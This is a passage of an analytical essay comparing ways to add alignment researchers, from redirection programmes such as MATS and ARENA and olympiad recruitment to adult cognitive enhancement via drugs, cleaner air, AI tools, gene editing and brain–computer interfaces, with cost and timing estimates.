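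Most people who complete MATS stay in AI safety. Kidd reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work in the field, and that 10% have founded AI safety organisations or teams. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports an older survey, in which 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or on methods of controlling AI, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Both sets of figures come from MATS itself, and neither shows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

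When ARENA's spring course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were being considered for jobs, two of them because of contacts they had made on the course. On average, participants rated their skill at testing language models 3.7 out of 10 at the start and 7.3 at the end, and guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. ARENA may therefore take a committed person about a month less than studying alone. One participant said they would never have got round to studying alone, and the course may do more for people like that.

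MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Improved skills add to what the field can do. A better CV or reference may only help one applicant get a job that another capable person would have taken, although it can also help employers choose well.

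Evidence on the quality of the work is thinner. About two-thirds of the alumni in the survey had published something since MATS, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. The shares are probably lower among all fellows, because people who are doing well are more likely to answer. *Applying to MATS* (2026) counts more than 160 papers by over 500 researchers, with more than 7,800 citations. Over 80% of Anthropic's first group of fellows produced papers, and later work by fellows includes Petri, a tool for auditing AI models. So within months, newcomers can produce research that others use. But much of this research is about present-day models, and citations don't measure whether it will help align systems more capable than people.

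Later problems are harder to count. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* warns that someone who looks successful by the usual measures can still end up in an unsuitable role or burn out.

### The size of the field

The latest full count is from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other safety work, such as policy. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical staff had grown by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. If both rates have continued, the field now has about 770 technical staff and 690 others.

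The author listed known organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive estimate of each one's staff numbers. The author also assumed that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. One commenter noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the technical count might still be too low by 50–100%. The author attributed some of the revision to the change of method. Even doubling the count would give only about 1,500 technical staff today, half the 3,000 implied by Benson-Tilsen's question about joining the field.

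The earlier estimates for childhood programmes assumed a field of 3,000. If the field is half that size, a childhood programme produces half as many alignment researchers, and iodised salt costs, in the best case, about $12 million per researcher instead of $6 million. If the share of people who become alignment researchers then grew tenfold by the 2050s, the cost would fall to about $1.2 million.

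At 21% growth a year, the number of technical staff doubles in under four years. Another commenter estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, which would make alignment researchers a shrinking share of the people working on AI.

### What ten million dollars would add

Suppose a funder spends $10 million on extra places at MATS. The number of alignment researchers this adds is

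(money ÷ cost per fellow) × *s* × *c* × *a*

where *s* is the share of fellows who stay in AI safety, *c* is the share of those who would not have entered the field otherwise, and *a* is the share of those who do alignment research instead of policy or other safety work.

The cost per fellow depends on whether it includes the extension. At current rates, 12 weeks of stipend and computing power come to $39,000, so Kidd's figure of $40,800 probably covers only the main programme. *Applying to MATS* says that about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme is in the extension, which means an average of 30 weeks per fellow. If every week costs the same, the full cost is

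$40,800 × 30/12 = $102,000

The table shows three cases. The middle case uses Kidd's 80% for *s*, but its values for *c* and *a* are guesses, as are nearly all the shares in the other two columns.

| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow | $102,000 | $102,000 | $40,800 |
| Fellows for $10 million | 98 | 98 | 245 |
| Stay in AI safety (*s*) | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Would not have entered otherwise (*c*) | 10% | 50% | 80% |
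| Do alignment research (*a*) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Extra alignment researchers | 2 or 3 | 29 | 141 |
| Cost of each | $4.1 million | $340,000 | $71,000 |

MATS could train 98 extra fellows within two years by adding about 16 to each of six rounds. At its present ratio of 100 mentors to 120 fellows, it would need about 14 more mentors per round, or about 34 more in the hopeful case.

Iodised salt in the severely deficient region imagined earlier would cost about $6 million per additional alignment researcher, about 18 times as much as redirection in the middle case. The salt costs about $2 for each child born, but only about one child in three million becomes an additional researcher, even with the more generous estimate of the field's size. The same $10 million would pay for five years of salt and yield one or two researchers, who would turn 27 between 2055 and 2059.

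Redirection's advantage grows when we account for delay. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, a benefit that takes two years has a 90% chance of coming in time, and one that takes 28 years has a 24% chance. After this adjustment, redirection does about 67 times as much for alignment per dollar as childhood intervention. If the annual chance is 20%, it does nearly 6,000 times as much. In the cautious case, the two programmes cost roughly the same per researcher, and redirection is better mainly because it is faster.

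The comparison leaves out most of the benefit of iodised salt, five years of which would protect five million children from an average loss of 15 IQ points. A redirected physicist, by contrast, gives up other work that may have been useful. The comparison also ignores wages. At a guess of $200,000 a year each, employing the 29 researchers in the middle case would cost nearly $6 million a year, though children who grew up to become researchers would need salaries too.

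Counting how many people each approach adds also leaves out when they do their work. Someone who joins the field in 2028 could work for 27 years, and train others, before the first child helped by the salt programme turns 27. But redirection depends on a supply of able adults, which healthier childhoods increase, so over a century the two approaches complement each other more than they compete.

### Mentors, jobs and AI companies

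More money won't buy places at this price indefinitely. The field has far more applicants than it can train. After turning away most of the 2,200 applicants, MATS still had about five candidates for every offer in the last stage of selection. Employers nevertheless complain of a shortage. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in August 2026 that a lack of people limited its growth more than a lack of money did. METR had 35 staff, wanted to become many times larger and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article.

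The people applying for fellowships are mostly not the people METR needs. Newcomers need someone to choose their problems and spot their mistakes, and the people who can do this are the ones employers want to lead their own projects. Programmes for beginners therefore take up senior researchers' time for a year or two before they produce any new senior researchers. This is a good argument for residencies aimed at professors and experienced engineers, even if they cost several times as much. Anthropic also argues that as AI models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior scientists have practised for years.

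Jobs for juniors may be the tighter limit. If the field of 1,460 people grows at the rates above, it will add about 370 jobs next year. Three MATS rounds of 100 fellows each would produce about 240 people who want to stay, so MATS alone could fill two-thirds of the new jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, an extra fellow mostly displaces someone else, and *c* is closer to 10% than to 50%. But the number isn't completely fixed, because MATS alumni have started more than 30 organisations and teams, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A funder who wants more researchers should probably fund some of these new employers as well as training.

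Some of the people trained will end up making AI more capable. ARENA admits that the skills it teaches apply to both kinds of work, and it tries to select people who are likely to choose safety. Company fellowships have also broadened. Anthropic's began with safety research, but USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems alongside safety and security. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a four-month fellowship for philosophers, economists and lawyers that pays $100,000–167,000. Part of the work is evaluating and improving Claude's abilities in the fellows' own subjects. Improving Claude's reasoning about philosophy could help with alignment, but it also makes Claude a more capable product.

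This loss matters less than it may seem, provided it stays small. If there are twenty builders for each alignment researcher, as guessed earlier, adding one person to alignment increases its numbers by twenty times the percentage that adding one builder increases theirs. A programme that sends nine people into alignment and one into building AI therefore still shifts the balance towards alignment. A general rise in ability adds people to both sides in the existing ratio, so redirection has an advantage over it apart from speed.

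### Students and olympiad contestants

People still in education fall between the thirty-year-old physicist and the newborn. A university student who is 21 in 2027 could be doing alignment research in about three years, and a 17-year-old would reach the typical age of a MATS fellow in ten years. With an annual hazard of 5%, the student has an 86% chance of getting there before transformative AI, and the 17-year-old has a 60% chance. With a hazard of 20%, those chances fall to 51% and 11%. Forethought accordingly considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

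The case for focusing on young people is that exceptional ability often shows early and that many who have it never get the chance to use it. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé tested both ideas in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) by tracing the careers of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where every contestant tries to solve the same six problems. Those with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more papers and received more citations. But contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer mathematics papers than those from rich countries with the same score.

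Since the scores were the same, a difference in mathematical ability at 17 is unlikely to explain the gap. If anything, a contestant who reached that score with poor schooling and little coaching may have been more able. Money, the quality of local universities and better-paid careers are more plausible reasons. Agarwal and Gaulé measured only research in mathematics, so some of the contestants who didn't become mathematicians may have done valuable work in other fields. Still, a scholarship and a visa might have turned these contestants into researchers without raising their IQ.

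Recruiting a few of these teenagers could add almost as many alignment researchers as a very large childhood programme. About 600 contestants compete each year, some more than once. If 5% of them eventually entered alignment, the field would gain up to 30 people a year. Raising the IQ of 50 million children a year by three points, with a good education for all of them, was estimated earlier to add 35 researchers. The 5% figure is high, about ten times the share assumed for able Americans, and reaching it would take scholarships, mentors and persistent contact. But the contestants' names are published, whereas nobody knows which of 50 million infants will become researchers.

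Existing programmes are open to talented people who have been overlooked, but reach them late. About half of MATS fellows are international, and the spring ARENA course had participants from India and Argentina as well as Europe and North America. But by the time people can apply, they have usually learned English, studied a technical subject and heard of the field. Someone looking for overlooked talent would have to start earlier, by supporting school competitions and paying university fees.

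Outreach to teenagers carries the risk that a gifted 16-year-old who learns that AI may transform the world could decide to build it. Adults also have a duty not to frighten children into a career, and a teenager who later chooses biology hasn't let anybody down. A programme that teaches mathematics well and mentions alignment as one good use for it would avoid most of these problems, but it would recruit fewer people.

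### Whether anyone alive is able enough

If Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen are right that alignment is too hard for the kind of researcher that exists today, a programme could double the number of alignment researchers without bringing a solution any closer.

Comments under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* show how much the number of people needed depends on the kind of problem. The author gave two extremes, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 workers and the law of gravitation with one, Isaac Newton, and listed several large scientific projects, including the Human Genome Project, that had needed a few thousand people. But those projects began with a fairly clear idea of what to do, and Benson-Tilsen complains that alignment has no such idea.

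The pessimistic view draws a strong conclusion from limited evidence. It is hard to know what the ablest people alive could do about alignment, because so few of them have spent ten years trying. About 2,300 Americans in their early twenties to early forties have IQs above 160, if the bell curve holds that far out. If they enter alignment at the 0.5% rate assumed for very able people in general, only about a dozen are working on it. Few people in the field have studied it for long, either. ARENA lasts five weeks and the longest MATS residency two years, while a physicist commonly trains for most of a decade before doing independent research.

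Benson-Tilsen could reply that some very able people, including him and his colleagues at MIRI, have tried for that long and have mostly become more pessimistic. That is real evidence, although a small group at one institution may share blind spots.

People who cannot solve alignment can still do useful work on AI risk. METR's staff measure how fast AI is improving, which governments would need to know before they agreed to slow it. Others design inspections or look for signs that a model is deceiving its users. If the only hope is a long delay while humanity becomes more intelligent, people of ordinary ability will have to secure that delay first.

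The pessimism is also at least as strong a reason to doubt childhood interventions, since they produce more people like those already alive. Only a method that raises cognitive ability well beyond the present human range would avoid the objection, and it would have to work on adults to be as fast as redirecting trained people.

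## Raising the cognitive ability of adults

The second fast route in premise 4 is to make trained adults more able, which redirecting a physicist does not do. Nobody has to wait for the recipients to grow up and finish school and university. A funder can also try to reserve the intervention for people who work on alignment, which is not possible with iodised salt.

Even a small cognitive gain would be useful if it went to AI safety researchers. If recent growth has continued, about 770 people now work full-time on technical AI safety. Making each of them 5% more productive would help alignment as much as adding 39 researchers, and it would help this year. Raising the IQ of 50 million children a year would add about 35 researchers a year, but not until the 2050s. However, if alignment is too hard for anyone now alive, only a large gain would help, and nobody yet knows how to produce one in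 adults.

### Stimulants, brain stimulation and training

Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine raise the brain's levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, which affect attention and motivation. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, mainly keeps people awake. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a single dose. Methylphenidate improved test performance by about 0.21 SD and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. Those gains would be about 3 and 2 points on the IQ scale, although the tests mostly measured memory, attention and self-control.

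The drugs look less useful on harder problems. In a 2023 study by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 people had to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On all three drugs, people took longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but ended up with less valuable knapsacks. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

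The results were slightly better in a trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues, who gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before short games against a computer. The players thought for longer on the drugs and lost more games on time. When those games were excluded, they scored higher with modafinil and methylphenidate. Researchers rarely work under such tight time limits, so this is mildly encouraging, but neither trial shows what months of regular use would do.

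Electrical stimulation has a weaker record in healthy people. The most common form passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect on cognition from a single session. Repeated sessions with an alternating current have had better results. In a 2022 study by Shrey Grover and colleagues, people aged 65 to 88 who received 20 minutes of stimulation a day for four days remembered word lists better for at least a month. This is promising for older people, but it is weak evidence that stimulation would help a 30-year-old whose memory is already good.

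Mental exercises mostly improve performance on the exercises themselves. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training, in which people practise holding and updating items in mind. They found no convincing evidence that the training improved reasoning or other measures of intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls drugs and brain training "weaksauce" without citing any trials, but the trials mostly support that verdict. Benson-Tilsen is slightly more favorable to magnetic stimulation of the brain, which might remove whatever holds a person back without raising their best performance. Better sleep probably works in a similar way, and it may help more than any of the drugs. Someone who loses two of twenty working days a month to tiredness would gain about 11% more working time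 by getting them back.

### Cleaner air and better nutrition

Bad air can also impair people's thinking, though the most famous result is hard to believe. Joseph Allen and colleagues had 24 office workers spend six days in a test office where the researchers secretly changed the air. On a test of decision-making, the workers scored 61% higher when the air contained fewer chemical vapours, and 101% higher when the office also had extra ventilation. But when 36 US Navy submariners took the same kind of test in air with up to 15,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, many times the level in a stuffy office, their scores did not fall.

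The evidence of harm from fine particles, such as soot and smoke, is stronger. Steffen Künn and colleagues used a computer to judge the moves of tournament chess players in Germany, and found that players made more mistakes when the air in the hall contained more particles, especially when they were short of time. An air filter costs a few hundred dollars, so a research group in a smoky city could sensibly buy one without waiting for better evidence.

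Correcting a deficiency can help an adult if the brain still needs the missing nutrient from day to day, as it does iron. Laura Murray-Kolb and John Beard gave young women iron or a placebo for 16 weeks, and those whose iron stores recovered improved on tests of attention, memory and learning.

Iodine helps adults much less, because it matters most for the brain before birth. In the first half of pregnancy, most cortical neurons form and then move outwards to their proper layers. Early on, the fetus depends on its mother for the thyroid hormone that regulates this process, because its own thyroid is not yet working. If the mother has too little iodine, the brain can end up with fewer connections and with neurons in the wrong places. An adult who lacks iodine may feel slow and tired, and treatment usually relieves that. But treatment does not move the misplaced neurons, so a programme that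 starts in 2027 cannot restore the IQ points that today's adults lost before birth.

### AI tools

AI tools help from the first day of use, and new versions come out several times a year. They improve what a person can do with the tool but leave unaided ability unchanged, which hardly matters while the tool is available. Estimates of the benefit range from almost nothing to a factor of four.

METR has run the most careful experiments. In its first, between February and June 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In February METR (2026) reported on a second study, in which 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Those who had been in the first study took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took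 4% less. In terms of speed, that is

1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2 times as fast, and 1 / 0.96 ≈ 1.04 times as fast.

The confidence intervals are wide enough that it is possible neither group gained anything. METR thinks both figures understate the gains, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to be missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it, including one who avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put others off.

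Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In a survey the company published in April 2026, they typically said that Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, made them four times as productive. METR (2026) describes the survey as a 130-person Slack poll. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size and framing of a similar survey, and concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk.

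In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complains that Anthropic never explained what "productive" meant. Staff may have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. That would overstate the benefit, because people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't bother to do without it. Or they may have meant that AI helped as much as having everyone work four times as many hours. Greenblatt guessed that the true multiplier in this stronger sense was about 1.55. A real fourfold gain would have shortened his median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3.

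METR's survey of 349 technical workers asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. For instance, a researcher can now quickly build an interactive dashboard, but it may add little to the project. Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR judged that the two whose public work it could look at were exaggerating. METR's staff, who know how badly people misjudge these gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

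Kwa worked from the amount of code instead of asking people. Suppose coding takes up a share *β* of a researcher's time, and AI multiplies the code they produce by *M* but helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, total output then rises by a factor of

*U* = *M*ᵝ

For the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, and staff who had spent half their time coding, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up routine coding more than critical coding. An early METR experiment gave tentative evidence that AI uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. If that is also true, *U* is about 2.

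| Estimate | Whose work | Method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, late 2025 | Open-source programmers | Experiment | 1.04–1.2 |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | Anthropic staff | Informed guess | 1.55 |
| METR, spring 2026 | Technical workers | Self-report of value | 1.4–2 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic researchers | Inferred from code | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic staff | Self-report | 4 |

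All of these figures are probably out of date. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The gain over having no AI is presumably larger. There is also evidence against Greenblatt's view. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, whereas METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic.

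Most businesses have noticed far less. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so their firms may not have made much effort to use it.

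Alignment researchers who run experiments on AI models do much the same work as Anthropic's staff, so they probably gain about as much from AI. Theorists gain less. By Kwa's formula, a theorist who spends a tenth of the week coding becomes only 8⁰·¹ ≈ 1.23 times as productive. That figure would be higher if AI also helped with proofs and reading. But Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment", and theoretical work depends mostly on judgement.

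AI developers use AI tools too, and often get the best ones first. Suppose these tools double the speed of both alignment research and AI development. Alignment researchers then do twice as much each year but have half as many years, so they finish no more work before transformative AI arrives than they would without the tools. AI tools improve the odds of a good outcome only if they speed up alignment more than development, or if a pause keeps transformative AI from arriving sooner. Until AI can do alignment research without human researchers, funders can help speed it up relative to development by paying for the researchers' computing time and access to the best models.

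### Editing the genes of an adult brain

Gene editing has raised higher hopes for a large gain than any other method for adults. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, published in December 2023 by two writers who use the names GeneSmith and kman, proposed changing hundreds of these variants in the brain cells of a living adult. Gene editors, which are molecular tools that find and change a chosen place in a cell's DNA, would swap variants linked to lower intelligence for ones linked to higher intelligence.

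Gene editors first have to reach the cells. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons behind the blood–brain barrier, a lining of the blood vessels that keeps most large molecules out. Doctors can inject editors packed in tiny fat particles, but most of the particles end up in the liver. Harmless viruses can reach neurons, but they can't carry much, and the immune system may attack a second dose. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia successfully treated a baby with an editor made for that one patient, but it corrected only a single mutation in the liver. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggested using ultrasound to help genes cross the barrier. Even with good delivery, editors sometimes damage DNA, and the risk grows with the number of edits.

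The other difficulty is that many of the relevant genes may affect intelligence only before adulthood. For example, a variant might raise intelligence by changing how many neurons form before birth. Editing that gene at 35 would do nothing, because those neurons formed decades ago. A gene that affects how synapses work throughout life is a better target. Nobody knows how much of the total effect comes from each kind of gene, because genetic studies compare people who have carried their variants since conception.

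A rough calculation shows how quickly the gain shrinks. Suppose a set of edits would add 60 IQ points if made in an embryo. If 40% of that comes from genes that still matter in adulthood, and the editors reach half the neurons, the adult might gain

60 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12 points.

These shares are guesses, and the gain may not be proportional to the number of cells edited. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be a very large gain for a working researcher, but well short of the 7 SDs above the mean that Benson-Tilsen wants.

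By 2026 kman had concluded that the proposal was "very overly optimistic" and could not work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. kman thought a very large project should still attempt them, but that a small one would make little progress. GeneSmith's company has been working on making many edits at once, which would help with embryos as well as adults, and GeneSmith describes the progress as slow but significant. No one has demonstrated the method even in animals. Another commenter on *We have to Upgrade* estimated that a technique that reliably made chimpanzees smarter would still need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it. On that estimate, a technique that appeared in 2027 would be ready for people around 2042.

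### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface reads signals from neurons, and sometimes sends signals back. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes on fine threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the brain. The company's first patient, who was paralysed below the shoulders, received one in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor and play chess by thought. This matters a great deal to someone who cannot use their hands, but a healthy person can already do the same things with a mouse.

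Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is at an earlier stage. It hopes to communicate with neurons through ultrasound and specially designed molecules, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Neither company has published evidence that its technology makes a healthy person reason, learn or remember better.

Faster communication with a computer might not make much difference. One reply to *We have to Upgrade* argued that people are limited more by how slowly they think than by how slowly they pass information to a machine. A deeper problem, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that nobody knows what a computer should send back to help a brain solve hard problems. He therefore prefers designs that connect neurons to other neurons, either between distant areas of one brain or between two people's brains. He estimates that linking areas of one brain would take more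 than a million connections to have a major effect, whereas current implants have fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which would be intolerable with a million connections.

Getting from a thousand connections to a million takes ten doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, reaching a million would take 70 years. Doubling every two years would cut that to 20. Neuralink plans to move faster than that. In 2025 it said it was aiming for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, and the same pace would bring a million in the early 2030s. Even then, researchers would have to find out whether an adult brain could learn to use the new connections for abstract thought.

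Linking two people might take a hundred times fewer connections, so Benson-Tilsen thinks it will probably become feasible soon and is worth trying. He isn't sure it would make anyone better at philosophical problems. Two colleagues can already talk, and communicating faster may not help much if both are stuck.

Forecasts of when substantial cognitive enhancement will be possible vary widely. *We have to Upgrade* gave a guess of about 15 years in 2023, with very large error bars. One commenter thought 30 years possible, but only with radical breakthroughs in technology and medicine. Another had left a neuroscience PhD after deciding that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic institutions fund cures for disease much more readily than improvements on normal ability. More recently, one *AI 2040* author said that brain–computer interfaces probably would not add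 3 or 4 SD, and that the scenario would have been different if they could.

Benson-Tilsen lists other adult methods that are even less developed. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a brain, or doctors might use signalling molecules to restore some of a child's capacity to learn. The transplanted neurons may not connect usefully to the existing ones, and restoring that capacity could have unpleasant side effects.

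### Whether an adult method would be faster than a new generation

Benson-Tilsen agrees that adult methods have an obvious advantage in principle, because they don't require waiting for children to grow up. He would probably leave reprogenetics to work on adult enhancement if there were a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects the adult route to take decades, so he doubts that it is faster than raising a new generation. This argument is only about large gains, so it doesn't apply to AI tools, air filters or a good night's sleep.

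His first reason is a lack of data. Billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, so researchers can learn which variants are associated with high intelligence without running an experiment. No comparable data exist for implants or brain drugs. A researcher who tries a new method on a volunteer and waits a year learns about one person, whose scores may have risen from practice with the tests.

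The experiments would also be slow, and researchers would have to run many of them one after another. Each new version of an implant or a gene editor might take years to build. A volunteer might then need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking it allowed, so a method that works could look like a failure at first. Researchers can use animals to test whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics. In reprogenetics, by contrast, scientists can test most of the laboratory steps quickly in cells and animals.

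Finally, an adult brain is harder to change. It has pruned many of its early connections, and protective structures have formed around some of its neurons. It has also largely finished growing, whereas a developing brain can adjust to a genetic change as it grows.

The point about data is weaker for gene editing than for implants, because adult editing would use the same genetic studies as embryo selection. But those studies measure the effect of carrying a variant for a whole life, so researchers would still have to find out what happens when it is added at age 35. The point about slow experiments seems right for anything that requires brain surgery, but it is less convincing for a drug, which many volunteers could try at once in a trial of ordinary length.

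Adult methods could still be as fast overall as childhood ones. If an adult method takes ten years to develop, starting in 2027, and its users then need three years to learn to think with it, their first useful research would come in 2040, when children born in 2028 will be 12. The table compares this case with one where development is slower, with iodised salt, and with germline engineering that becomes ready in 2046, assuming that each method eventually works.

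| Route begun in 2027 | First useful research | In time at a 5% annual hazard | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult method, 10 years of development | 2040 | 51% | 25% | 5.5% |
| Adult method, 20 years of development | 2050 | 31% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Iodised salt | 2055 | 24% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Adult method, 30 years of development | 2060 | 18% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Germline engineering, ready in 2046 | 2074 | 9% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |

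On this timetable, an adult method could take 30 years to develop and still produce results 14 years before germline engineering. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about reprogenetics than the table's dates suggest. If reprogenetics were also ready in ten years, and the children began work at 20, they would start in 2057, still 17 years after the enhanced adults.

His case therefore depends more on whether an adult method would work at all. If *q* is the chance that it does, and reprogenetics is certain to work and equally powerful, the two routes are equally good when

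*q* = (1 − *h*)¹⁷

which is 42% at a hazard of 5% and 17% at a hazard of 10%. Benson-Tilsen could reasonably put *q* below either figure, since nobody has a method for adults that there is strong reason to expect to work. He also expects reprogenetics to produce larger gains, which raises the bar further. But reprogenetics is not certain to work either, and that lowers it. At a hazard of 20% an adult method would need only about a 2% chance of success, although both routes would then probably be too late.

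Iodised salt is more likely to work than either. But a few hundred people who already understand alignment could directly use an adult method that added 30 points. Even a one-in-twenty chance of such a method might be worth more to alignment than a reliable salt programme, depending on what the research costs.

AI may increase the time advantage of adult interventions over childhood ones. It could cut years from development by helping scientists design better editors, electrodes and delivery particles, but it cannot make a child grow up faster. Trials in people would still take time, because a side effect that appears after three years takes three years to find. The same AI would also bring transformative AI closer, so adult interventions might be developed faster and still arrive after it.

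Someone deciding whether to fund adult methods could start small by funding the organisation kman is starting, which plans to spend a year mapping the possible methods and the obstacles to each. That could show whether any has a believable path to working within ten years, long before anyone has to pay for a project on the scale Benson-Tilsen has in mind.
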